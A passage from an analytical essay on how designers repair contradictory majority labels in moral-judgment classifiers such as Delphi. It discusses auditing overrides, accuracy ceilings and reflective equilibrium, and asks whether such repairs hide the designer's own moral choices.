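| Constraint responsible | Wrong ↔ (Harm ∧ Intent) |
| Annotators overruled | the 30 who accepted everything and the 30 who accepted only Intent |

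Reversing a verdict on a reason also has a direction, because an unintended harm looks less bad than an intended one. Some overrides, such as reversing "the lie is worse than the theft", have no direction.

A designer who plans ahead can easily keep the vote shares. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which also uses Reddit posts about personal conflicts, keeps every commenter's judgment and gives each post a consensus level from 0.5 to 1.0. If that level is the larger side's share of the votes, the margin is twice the level minus 1, so a level of 0.6 means a margin of 20% of the votes.

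Finding the responsible constraint takes more work when several apply to the same question. The designer can drop one constraint at a time, repeat the repair, and see which removal restores the majority verdict. This takes little computation with a solver, but a logic loss requires a new training run for each constraint.

### Forced overrides and mistakes

A final verdict can differ from the majority's because the labels conflicted or because the model got it wrong. To tell these apart, the designer checks each group of labels against the constraints and keeps the answers of an unrepaired model (one trained with λ at zero) for comparison.

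| Majority labels | Unrepaired model | Final verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| conflict | matches the majority | differs | forced override |
| conflict | differs | differs | unclear, since the model's mistake may have removed the conflict |
| consistent | matches the majority | differs | damage done by the repair |
| consistent | differs | differs | a mistake that the repair missed |
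| consistent | differs | matches | a mistake that the repair corrected |

Implication bias would appear in the third row, for example if a logic loss trained the model to predict no intent in texts whose labels never conflicted. The designer should fix that damage rather than defend it as necessary for consistency.

The labels may also conflict because annotators made mistakes. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested for this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts where the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either worker highlighted were highlighted by both. Average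 overlap was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.586) as for pairs who agreed (0.568).

If careless reading had caused the disagreements, the overlap should have been lower for pairs who disagreed. It wasn't, which is decent evidence that most of these pairs had read the same post and judged it differently. The overlap wouldn't reveal whether someone read carefully but clicked the wrong button, though, and Muhumuza and colleagues admit that three workers per post are too few to rule out noise.

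With more annotators, a designer can look for a pattern in each person's answers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated as safe or unsafe. The researchers fitted a short list of rules to each person's ratings and compared it with rules fitted to experts' ratings. Some people had rated a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others had understood the task but thought that a chatbot shouldn't just change the subject when a user says something harmful, a question the instructions didn't settle. The first group's ratings need correcting before anyone counts overrides, but the second group's are real votes, and the audit should record when they are overruled.

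### The accuracy ceiling

The obvious way to score a repair is to measure its accuracy against the majority labels, and the field relies on such comparisons. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 75% compare the model's judgments with a reference standard, often crowd workers' answers, and 41% test whether the judgments are consistent.

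When labels conflict, no consistent model can reach full accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,000 groups of three questions, and the labels are contradictory in a fraction f of the groups. If each contradictory group needs one override, a fully consistent model must miss at least 1,000f of the 3,000 labels. Therefore

highest possible accuracy = 1 − f/3.

With f = 12%, a consistent model must miss at least 120 labels, so it can score at most 96%. A model that contradicts itself in all 120 groups can score 100%, so a designer who picks the most accurate model will pick the contradictory one. If a consistent model scores 94%, it could have avoided only two of the six points it lost. Scoring the other 880 groups separately measures avoidable mistakes more clearly, because a consistent model can score 100% on them. DelphiHYBRID's two-point loss on the Norm Bank may also be partly or wholly unavoidable,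 but nobody has reported how many of those labels conflict.

Accuracy is also the same whichever verdict is overridden. For the hundred annotators, reversing any one of Intent, Harm or Wrong leaves two of the three labels correct. Counting disagreements with individual annotators would distinguish between the three overrides, but the median rule always scores best on that count because it is defined to minimise those disagreements. A designer who thinks reasons matter more would therefore weight the answers before counting.

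Average accuracy can hide poor performance on the questions where overrides are most likely. A standard model trained on HateXplain's majority labels was right about 69% of the time overall. Muhumuza and colleagues found that it was right on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of disputed ones, and training on vote shares didn't narrow the gap. They write that roughly 70% of predictions on disputed posts match the majority, but the accuracy they report is 58%. Another 29% match a dissenting worker, and the remaining 13% or so match nobody, so they are plainly mistakes whatever one thinks of majority voting.

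The score can rank models in the wrong order. When Ren and colleagues gave their classifier more capacity to learn each annotator's habits, it predicted individual answers better but matched the merged labels less well. They attribute part of the drop to noise, because producing one merged answer required the model to predict how annotators would judge kinds of tweets they had never seen.

### Which way the overrides go

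A repair may systematically make a classifier stricter or more lenient, which is easy to test from the record. In an invented example, 31 of a repair's 40 forced overrides moved a verdict toward "wrong". If each override were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would be about 0.0007.

But an even split is often the wrong baseline, because it depends on which verdicts the repair could have overridden.

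| What the repair could have changed | Expected moves toward "wrong" out of 40 |
|---|---|
| One verdict in a paraphrase pair labelled "wrong" and "not wrong" | 20 |
| One verdict in a group labelled "harmful, intended, not wrong" | 13.3 |
| Any of a pool of verdicts on acts, 80% of them "not wrong" | 32 |

In the second row, only one of the three possible changes condemns the act, so a random choice among them would condemn it a third of the time. The probability of 31 or more such overrides out of 40 would then be about 1 in 75 million. In the third row, 31 is one fewer than expected. If the designer uses the premise-based procedure on groups like those in the second row, all 40 overrides go toward "wrong" by design, so there is nothing to test.

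Annotators may also be surer when they call something wrong than when they excuse it, in which case any rule that protects large majorities will tend to move verdicts toward "wrong". It is therefore fairer to compare the repair with the median rule on the same groups. Suppose the median rule would have moved 28 of the 40 groups toward "wrong", and the two methods go in opposite directions in only five groups, with the repair stricter in four and more lenient in one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 38% of the time, so the repair's apparent severity would come almost entirely from the votes.

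These probabilities assume that the overrides are independent. If the 40 overrides are ten acts in four wordings each, they count as closer to ten independent decisions, and the evidence is much weaker. A lopsided result also doesn't show that the repair is wrong, since the stricter verdicts might be better.

### Rerunning the repair with other settings

A designer can find which verdicts depend on the settings by repeating the repair with different question weights, fuzzy operators and values of λ, then listing every verdict that changes.

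The next table does this for the hundred annotators, using a model trained on the vote shares whose three outputs can vary freely. The semantic loss uses the full rule. The fuzzy losses use only "if Harm and Intent, then Wrong", and each equals 1 minus that rule's truth value.

| Loss | Overridden at λ = 1 | Overridden at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Intent | Harm and Intent |
| Reichenbach, with product | none | Intent |
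| Kleene-Dienes, with minimum | Intent | Intent |
| Łukasiewicz | none | none |

The verdict on Intent changes from run to run, and the contradiction remains in three of the eight runs. All eight runs give the verdict "not wrong", but none of them changed the weights of the questions. Under the median rule, the verdict becomes "wrong" once a vote on a reason counts more than twice as much as a vote on the conclusion. A sensitivity check that varies only the technical settings can therefore miss the most important choice, which is how to weight the questions.

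The designer should fix the range of settings before seeing any results, since a narrow enough range will make any repair look stable. Repeating each run from several random starting points also helps, so that the designer doesn't attribute the outcome of a tie to λ when the starting point decided it.

### Who was overruled

A repair often favours one group of annotators. After the median rule reverses Intent, the final verdicts match all three answers of the 36 people who accepted only Harm. They differ from two of the three answers given by the 30 who accepted everything, and from two of the three given by the 30 who accepted only Intent. If the repair reverses Wrong instead, the verdicts match every answer of the 30 who accepted everything and none from the four who rejected everything.

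Research on label aggregation suggests that majority voting does not always overrule people at random. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that it typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. In the chatbot ratings, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had distinctive reasons for calling replies unsafe when the overall majority called them safe. These reasons explained less of the disagreement for women, white people, Generation Z and people with degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories. Women were the majority in that dataset, which suggests that who gets overruled depends on who was hired. Because the method's rules can only count towards "unsafe", it would not detect a group that the majority overruled for being too lenient.

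Other results suggest a smaller role for demographics. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four tasks. The best predictor of agreement between the models and the humans was how much the humans disagreed with each other, rather than their demographics. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge the "cancelling" of public figures, found no significant relationship between annotators' demographic traits and their scores on a moral questionnaire. It grouped them by their questionnaire answers instead.

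A designer who keeps an anonymous identifier for each annotator can do the same, and count how often each person is overruled without knowing anything else about them. There should be a separate count for each kind of question. Ren and colleagues found two annotators who both leaned towards seeing harm in tweets but leaned in opposite directions when judging fairness. The counts should also separate verdicts overruled for being too strict from those overruled for being too lenient. If a repair overrules parents ten times for being too strict about punishment and ten times for being too lenient about truancy, the net figure is zero even though they were overruled twenty times.

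Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, warn about this kind of cancellation when researchers pool annotations across comments. They also estimate, based mainly on two unusually large datasets, that tracing a split to particular groups takes up to about 20 annotators per item, while most language datasets have three to five. Their scores for individual groups are hard to interpret, because the formula they print gives a positive score to a group that is unusually divided internally, but they interpret a positive score as the group disagreeing with everyone else. Annotator demographics are often missing too. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half, 78 of them, report none.

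Repair may also make the classifier worse at answering as the overruled annotators would. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three language models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models increasingly gave that side's answer even when told to answer from the other side, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer was the other side's. That training was one-sided on every question, so it was a much stronger intervention than a repair that overrides 4% of labels. Still, if the classifier can follow instructions, the designer can check for a similar loss by asking it to answer as the overruled annotators would, before and after the repair, and comparing the answers.

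### A blind check by people

Some overrides may be improvements, and only people can judge which ones. To avoid the doubts about the Reddit study's check, the designer should audit only overridden cases, hide the repaired verdict from the reviewers and have several of them judge each case.

It is more useful to show reviewers the whole conflict than to ask them only "Was the harm intended?" They would see the three majority verdicts and the rule that connects them, listed in random order, and say which of the four they would give up. This resembles the "metavote" that Kornhauser and Sager wanted for judges. It also lets reviewers reject the rule, which no repair in this position would do. If reviewers resemble the original annotators and answer only the question about intent, about 60% will say yes and the override will appear to fail, but this result only repeats the first vote.

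With four options, random guessing would match the repair's choice a quarter of the time. Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. If reviewers agree with the repair in 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 46% to 72%.

### More consistent, but no wiser

A classifier can become more consistent without its judgment improving. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* when they trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google language model, to argue well about moral dilemmas in the hope that better arguments would lead to better judgments.

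The dilemmas came from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A larger model extracted 185 candidates and translated each into logic. The solver Z3 then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight answers arguing from each of five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared every pair of answers in both orders and treated the pair as tied if its preference changed with the order. Training then made answers like the winners more likely.

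Afterwards, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model on questions from outside the training set.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Reversals fell by more than half, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before and was less accurate on fables. It had learned to sound decisive, using "must" and "should" more and hedging less, but it also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

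Consistency under reordering was also easy to get without training. Putting four arbitrary worked examples in the prompt cut the untrained model's reversals to 4.3% and raised the share of posts in which it accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 81.4%.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, but it is also an inconsistency, because the model reads the same quarrel from each side and tells both narrators that they are in the right. The training therefore improved one kind of consistency and left another almost unchanged. The fables are the clearest remaining evidence about judgment, but the drop there is only 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8), and the test accepts only one moral per fable.

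The experiment provides little direct evidence about logic losses, because the reward was the model's own rating of an argument's quality, no formula linked one verdict to another, and there were no majority labels to override. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version once, although two variants of the training showed the same pattern.

The comparison would be easy to repeat with a logic loss. The designer could leave one rule out of training and set aside some acts on which the annotators were nearly unanimous. If violations fell for the trained rules but not for the omitted one, and accuracy dropped on the acts set aside, the classifier would have learned to satisfy the formulas without getting better at judging acts.

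## Whether the repair is the designer's own moral judgment

An audit can show which majority verdicts a repair overrode and whose answers it rejected, but not whether the designer was entitled to reject them. A critic could say that designers who claim to be "removing inconsistencies" are substituting their own moral opinions and publishing them under the annotators' name.

### The charge as an argument

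Spelled out, the charge goes like this:

1. When majority verdicts conflict, several consistent sets of verdicts could replace them.
2. Consistency doesn't favour any of these sets, so something else has to.
3. The designer chooses that something else.
4. Different choices lead the classifier to condemn different acts.
5. Therefore the designer has made a moral judgment.

Four consistent sets satisfy the hundred annotators' rule, so the designer has to choose among them. The choice would disappear only if the constraints allowed a single set, as they did in the human-rights test for Delphi, where the designers fixed "yes" as the right answer for every group. But fixing the answer was itself a moral judgment (a good one, most people would say), so a stricter constraint doesn't spare the designer from making one.

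It is less clear that a repair has to be chosen, since a designer can leave the contradiction in place or withhold some of the verdicts. The choice can also depend on chance. When a model trains on majority labels with a semantic loss, three repairs can tie. The model's random starting point may then break the tie, in which case no one's moral opinion determined the choice.

The designer may have chosen few of the settings, since many come from a tutorial or a software library's defaults. Still, only the designer was in a position to change them.

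Some inconsistencies can be repaired without changing the verdict on an act. For the hundred annotators, reversing Harm or Intent leaves the act "not wrong", and only reversing Wrong condemns it. The choice between Harm and Intent still matters, because reversing Intent makes the act an accident, while reversing Harm makes it a failed attempt to hurt someone. But when two paraphrases of an act get opposite verdicts, every repair changes a verdict.

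The conclusion goes too far, though. A hospital administrator who puts a waiting list in alphabetical order hasn't judged whose life matters more, but a patient called Zhang would be right to demand an explanation. Similarly, a designer who sets λ to keep training stable hasn't judged anyone's conduct. The argument does establish that the designer made a choice with moral consequences and owes people a reason for it. The choice is a moral judgment if the designer made it because reasons matter more than bare verdicts, but not if the designer made it because training ran smoothly. The latter case isn't reassuring, because it means nobody considered the moral question.

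### What logic and tuning can settle

Designers can reply that coherence is a formal demand, like asking for a set of accounts to balance. Munir and colleagues say something similar about their Reddit system. They write that the solver's role is to perform "consistency management" over reasons that people gave, not to judge morality.

The comparison with accounts fails on a crucial point, because conflicting majority verdicts may not contain a mistake. All hundred annotators meant what they said, and none of them contradicted themselves. When the books don't balance, by contrast, some entry is wrong, and the accountant has to find it rather than change whichever entry is easiest to change.

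The reply applies especially poorly to the Reddit system. Its solver has no hard constraints, so it had no inconsistency to manage, and the quality scores decided the outcome. Munir and colleagues wanted those scores to make "epistemic authority and sound reasoning" outweigh popularity. That is a respectable view about who should count in moral disputes, but a committed democrat would reject it.

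Jiang and colleagues chose the weights in DelphiHYBRID that worked best on development data, so another reply is that the weights don't reflect anyone's personal convictions. But the data has to include right answers, and for the adversarial questions, each right answer was itself the majority vote of five annotators.

A designer can't determine how to override majority labels by tuning on majority labels. Suppose a designer has 1,000 acts whose verdicts conflict exactly as the hundred annotators' do, and wants the best weight w for questions about reasons under the median rule. The rule reverses the majority verdict on Intent when w is below the threshold of 2, and the majority verdict on Wrong when w is above it.

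| Questions that the score counts | Accuracy when w is below 2 | Accuracy when w is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, Intent and Wrong | 67% | 67% |
| Wrong only | 100% | 0% |
| Harm and Intent only | 50% | 100% |

The data don't favor any answer if the score counts every question, but if the score counts only some of them, the data strongly support whichever answer the designer had already built into it.

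Tuning on clearer cases doesn't show a designer which majority verdict to override when verdicts conflict. Jiang and colleagues separated the questions on which all five annotators agreed from those on which they didn't, and a designer might tune on the unanimous ones because their labels are more trustworthy. The designer can learn a lot from these cases about correcting the model's mistakes. But if consistent annotators are unanimous on every question about an act, the labels for that act can't conflict, so there is no need to choose between majorities.

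### Reflective equilibrium

The most serious defence of a repair is that it does what careful moral thinkers do anyway. This practice is called reflective equilibrium, and Delphi's designers borrowed it from Rawls. It adjusts two things, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, call a person's commitments and the theory that systematizes them.

Giving up a judgment, even a widely held one, is a normal part of reflective equilibrium. But neither principles nor verdicts on particular cases automatically take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", from particular situations up to first principles.

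Until recently it was hard to say whether this settles which judgment should go, because philosophers had described the method only loosely. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model that a computer can run. It scores a person's position on three measures:

- Account is how well the theory agrees with the person's commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and falls a little when the theory implies something the person hasn't accepted.
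- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- Faithfulness falls when the person drops or denies something they believed at the start.

The overall score is

αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. The person alternates between finding the best theory for their current commitments and finding the best commitments for their current theory, and stops when neither changes.

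In one of the model's test cases, a person holds three particular claims and a general claim that contradicts one of them. A rival general claim implies all three. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the best position replaces the original general claim with the rival, which looks like sensible reasoning. In another case, the starting commitments fit two incompatible theories equally well. The model then has two best positions, and the person ends up in one of them at random.

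Beisbart and colleagues conclude that there is no reflective equilibrium without trade-offs. How conservative the method is, for example, depends on the weight given to faithfulness; some philosophers complain that it is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues consider three ways to set the weights: they could be fixed as part of the method, depend on the topic, or be left to each person. They leave the question open, but warn that letting each person choose could make the method look arbitrary.

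### Running the model on the hundred annotators

The majority verdicts "harmful", "intended" and "not wrong" can serve as the starting commitments, with the annotators' rule as a fixed logical connection. Because there are only three questions, a single mismatch has a large effect, lowering account or faithfulness to 1 − (1/3)², or about 0.89. The table uses the published weights and pairs each set of verdicts with its best theory.

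| Harm, Intent, Wrong | Best theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | "The act was wrong" | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.989 |
| yes, yes, no (contradictory) | "The act was wrong" | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 0.961 |
| yes, no, no | "The harm was not intended" | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.950 |
| no, yes, no | "The act was not harmful" | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.950 |

The model classifies the act as wrong for the sake of simplicity, against the median rule and 70 of the annotators. Given the rule, the single statement "the act was wrong" implies that the act was harmful and that the harm was intended, so one principle covers all three verdicts, whereas no single statement covers "yes, no, no".

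No set of positive weights makes the median rule's answer, "yes, no, no", the best position. If faithfulness weighs more than account, the best position keeps the contradiction, which Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't count as an equilibrium. If systematicity has zero weight and account weighs more than faithfulness, the three single overrides tie.

A philosopher would object that "this act was wrong" is hardly a theory. The model allows it because any sentence can serve as a principle, although Beisbart and colleagues note that users can restrict which sentences go in. The model also treats every commitment as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues say that adding weights would be straightforward, and a designer could base them on the vote margins. Both changes are reasonable, but a designer who makes them is deciding what counts as a principle and how much weight to give the votes. The appeal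 to reflective equilibrium was supposed to justify decisions of this kind.

A deeper problem is that it is unclear whose equilibrium this would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judgments in reflective equilibrium are the views that the moral deliberator actually holds. Nobody holds the combination "harmful, intended, not wrong". Each of the hundred annotators has a consistent set of answers and no reason to revise any of them, yet the repair applies to them a method meant for one person whose own judgments conflict.

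A designer could use reflective equilibrium personally, treating the annotators' votes as evidence and asking what to believe about the act. That would be a good use of the method, but the result would be the designer's considered moral judgment, as the critic said.

### Claims of neutrality

Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from examples lets researchers "minimize the role of their own value commitments". Writing rules for a machine requires deciding which principles are worth considering, whereas collecting many people's views on simple, familiar situations requires less of the researcher's own judgment. They concede that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they inevitably made some value-laden choices.

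This comparison is fair, because a classifier trained on 1.7 million judgments depends less on its designers' opinions than one with ten handwritten rules. But it depends more on the opinions of the people who labelled the data, and the designers still chose whom to ask. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that, despite some inconsistencies, it tended to mirror the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups.

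Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject the idea of a purely descriptive moral classifier. They were writing about an earlier version of Delphi, whose designers called it a model of descriptive ethics. If the aim were to describe what people think, they argue, the project should be compared with surveys and behavioural experiments. Delphi instead judges new situations, and a moral judgment is by nature a claim about how things ought to be. They also hold that an average of people's judgments can't substitute for ethics, because societies work out their norms through debate and dissent, which a machine cuts short when it issues verdicts it can't be held responsible for.

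Talat and colleagues overstate one part of this. An output such as "about 60% of the annotators would say the harm was intended" describes opinion without prescribing anything. A designer could make a classifier much more descriptive just by rewording its answers.

A designer who repairs the verdicts can no longer say that the system only reports what most annotators said. Without a repair, "harmful, intended, not wrong" is an accurate report of three majorities. After the median rule reverses Intent, "not intended" is a false report, since most annotators said the act was intended. The designer can defend the new verdict only as a better answer to the moral question or as a fair compromise, and both are claims about what ought to be. So the argument that examples keep researchers' values out might apply to Delphi, but it doesn't apply to DelphiHYBRID. The repair also removes a useful warning,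 because someone who saw the contradiction would suspect that people disagree about the act.

Jiang and colleagues give a separate defence of the rules in DelphiHYBRID. They say that using Gert's principles is "not an endorsement of any specific moral framework", only a demonstration that a system can include one, and that other sets of rules would also work. They also note that no existing theory claims to list every moral rule that people use. This defence is reasonable for a research prototype, and they say plainly that Delphi isn't ready to serve as an authority on how to live.

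It wouldn't be much of a defence for a system in use. The choice of Gert's rules doesn't matter if a different set would produce the same verdicts. Otherwise, people affected by the system are subject to Gert's principles whether or not anyone endorses them.

### When an override protects a minority

A repair can also override a majority that is prejudiced. Suppose 10% of annotators say it is wrong for a man and a woman to hold hands in public, and 55% say it is wrong for two men. A designer pairs the two descriptions and penalizes the squared difference between the model's outputs. Once the penalty's weight λ exceeds 1/7, the model's verdict on the two men changes to "not wrong". Few people would call overriding the majority in this case an abuse of power.

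The penalty is not designed to protect anyone, though. Suppose the shares were 45% for the man and woman and 90% for the two men. At the same λ, the verdict on the man and woman would change to "wrong", and the verdict on the two men would stay "wrong". The penalty favours the verdict with the larger margin, so it helps a minority only where people accept the conduct in general by a larger margin than they condemn it in that minority.

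Munir and colleagues make protecting minorities one of their main arguments. They call majority voting a source of "epistemic injustice" because it drowns out people whose experience differs from the norm, and suggest that their method can bring minority perspectives forward. But a comment gains influence in their system when GPT-5.1 scores it highly on criteria such as justification and fairness, so the method helps minorities who argue in a style the model rates highly. Someone who knows from experience that a remark was cruel, and says so angrily in one line, would probably lose influence.

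A designer who wants to protect a particular group can say so and choose a method to suit that aim. Delphi+ came close to this. Its designers picked queries about identity and justice to reduce the model's biases, and anyone who disagreed with that aim could identify and challenge it.

### Does a group's verdict have to be coherent?

All of this assumes that the contradiction needed repairing. Philip Pettit, often with Christian List, has argued that a group which makes plans and promises has to keep its judgments consistent, because nobody could otherwise rely on it or hold it to its word. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly thought the state should act on one coherent set of principles even when citizens disagree about justice. He objected to "checkerboard" laws that compromise between two camps, such as a law allowing abortion only to women born in odd-numbered years.

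These arguments apply well to a company that uses a classifier to decide which posts to remove. If the company tells one user that her post was harmful and intended to harm but not wrong, and then removes a similar post by someone else, neither user can work out what the rule is. The company acts on the verdicts and has to justify them, so it is fair to expect them to be consistent.

They don't apply well to the annotators. A hundred people who answered questions separately for pay never formed a group in Pettit's sense, and never undertook to act together or to stand behind a joint statement. The demand for coherence therefore comes from the company's position, not from anything the annotators did. If the company needs a coherent policy, it can consult the votes and adopt one under its own name, but it can't honestly present the repaired verdicts as the annotators' view.

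Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a single rational agent doesn't need the global coherence that expected utility theory demands, and that developers could build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. Their argument is about preferences, so "harmful, intended, not wrong" is still contradictory for someone who accepts the rule. But it does bear on how far a repair should reach. A designer might require consistent verdicts about each act without forcing a complete ranking of lies, thefts and broken promises.

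A classifier can also avoid the problem by reporting vote shares, without overruling anyone. Reporting the four groups of annotators is better still, because readers can then see that no one holds all three majority views.

Someone still has to act on the shares, but often needs only one verdict to do so. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post can rely on the answers to Wrong alone, without taking a position on intent. The conflict arises when the system also has to give reasons.

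### Three tests for a hidden choice

A choice can have moral consequences without being hidden. Calling it hidden seems fair when it meets three conditions:

- It changes verdicts.
- The designer hasn't disclosed it.
- Nobody could have predicted it from the designer's stated aim.

The last condition is there because people can object to a stated aim. If the aim is "We want every verdict to follow from reasons that a majority accepts", people can predict that the designer will use the premise-based procedure, and a critic who cares more about outcomes can say so in advance. They can't predict which verdict will be overridden if the aim is only "We want to remove contradictions".

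The table applies the tests to several choices from the systems described so far. The last row is an invented example of a programmer who freezes one of two paraphrases during training and doesn't report it.

| Choice | Changes verdicts | Undisclosed | Unpredictable from the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data for Delphi+ | yes | no | no |
| Weights in DelphiHYBRID | yes | no | yes |
| Ignoring commenters' own verdicts in the Reddit system | very probably | no | yes |
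| Logit pairing for identity terms | yes | no | partly |
| Freezing one paraphrase without saying so | yes | yes | yes |

Only the invented example meets all three conditions. Jiang and colleagues published their weights, and Munir and colleagues published their decision tree and the solver's setup. Garg and colleagues themselves reported the unwelcome side effects of logit pairing. Academic researchers publish their methods, so it is mostly unfair to accuse them of hiding moral judgments in their repairs.

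Disclosure of this kind can still leave readers unaware of how a setting affects the verdicts. Someone who reads that Delphi's verdict has a weight of 3 won't realize that it takes four opposing rule nodes to override it unless they work through the algebra. Munir and colleagues disclosed every part of their method but then presented the stricter verdicts as a discovery about morality, although a premise-based procedure would tend to produce them anyway. They seem not to have noticed the choice themselves. A setting is properly disclosed only when the designer also reports its effect on the verdicts.

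Halpern and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chatbot training. Fitting one score to conflicting judgments sets the trade-offs between people's values "while obscuring the mechanism used to resolve them". One of their examples closely resembles the effect of extra paraphrases on a repair. Chatbots often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies can change what the reward model learns, although that number reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. People could miss this effect even if the developer disclosed the entire dataset.

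The undisclosed cases are probably more common outside research. If a company publishes only its moderation classifier's accuracy, it discloses none of the repair's settings. An implication bias that trained the model to ignore self-defence would then meet all three conditions.

### What the alternatives leave open

The easiest remedy is to publish the rule, which leaves the choice with the designer but lets other people argue about it. "We choose the consistent verdicts with the fewest disagreements, counting every question equally" is a complete description, and anyone with the votes can check the result. "We added a semantic loss with λ = 1" is incomplete, because hardly anyone could predict from it that the repair will override the verdict on Intent. This difference is a reason to prefer a voting rule applied before training to a penalty applied during it.

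Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the standards it follows, with different standards for different roles. For a repair, the parties would agree on a rule for choosing which conflicting verdict to override before anyone knew which acts it would affect, though someone would still have to decide who has a stake.

Abstaining is hard because the verdicts a classifier still reports can imply an answer to the question it skips. Suppose it withholds only its verdict on Intent. It still reports "harmful" and "not wrong", and anyone who knows the rule can infer that the harm wasn't intended. Withholding only Harm or only Wrong has the same effect, because any two of the three verdicts determine the third. The classifier therefore has to withhold at least two, and if it withholds exactly two, the designer decides which one it reports. If it withholds all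 three, somebody still has to decide what happens by default. On a website where posts stay up unless the classifier condemns them, for example, abstaining leaves the post up, just as a verdict of "not wrong" would.

When nobody needs a single verdict, DelphiHYBRID could output its graph of conflicting judgments, as Jiang and colleagues mention. This would tell a user more than abstaining alone. If the act were killing a bear to save a child, the user would see that killing the bear counts against it and saving the child counts for it. The designer's rules would still determine which considerations appear in the graph.

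Returning the conflict to the annotators respects them most. As in a blind audit, it is useful to ask them which verdict the group should give up. If each annotator protects their own beliefs, 36 would give up "intended", 30 "harmful" and 30 "not wrong", with 4 undecided between the first two. The group would then give up "intended", although far less than a majority would have chosen to.

The result of a head-to-head vote between condemning the act and calling the harm unintended depends on the 30 people who accept only Intent. If they care most about the verdict on the act, 70 people vote to clear it, but if they care most about recognizing the intent, 60 vote to condemn it. So the annotators can make the decision, but the designer still chooses the options they vote on.

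Users could also choose whose judgments count. Munir and colleagues describe Jury Learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that aggregates the judgments of selected "moral juries" to make such value choices visible. They point out that it doesn't guarantee consistent results. A jury of nine drawn equally from the three main groups of annotators would vote six to three for both Harm and Intent but six to three against Wrong, which reproduces the contradiction.

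The contradiction disappears when more than half of the jurors give the same three answers, because that group then wins every vote. A user can get a coherent verdict by choosing jurors who already agree, but that choice also determines the verdict. This may be acceptable when the user is deciding what to see in their own feed. It is much less acceptable when the verdict is about another person, because that person would presumably want a say in choosing the jurors.
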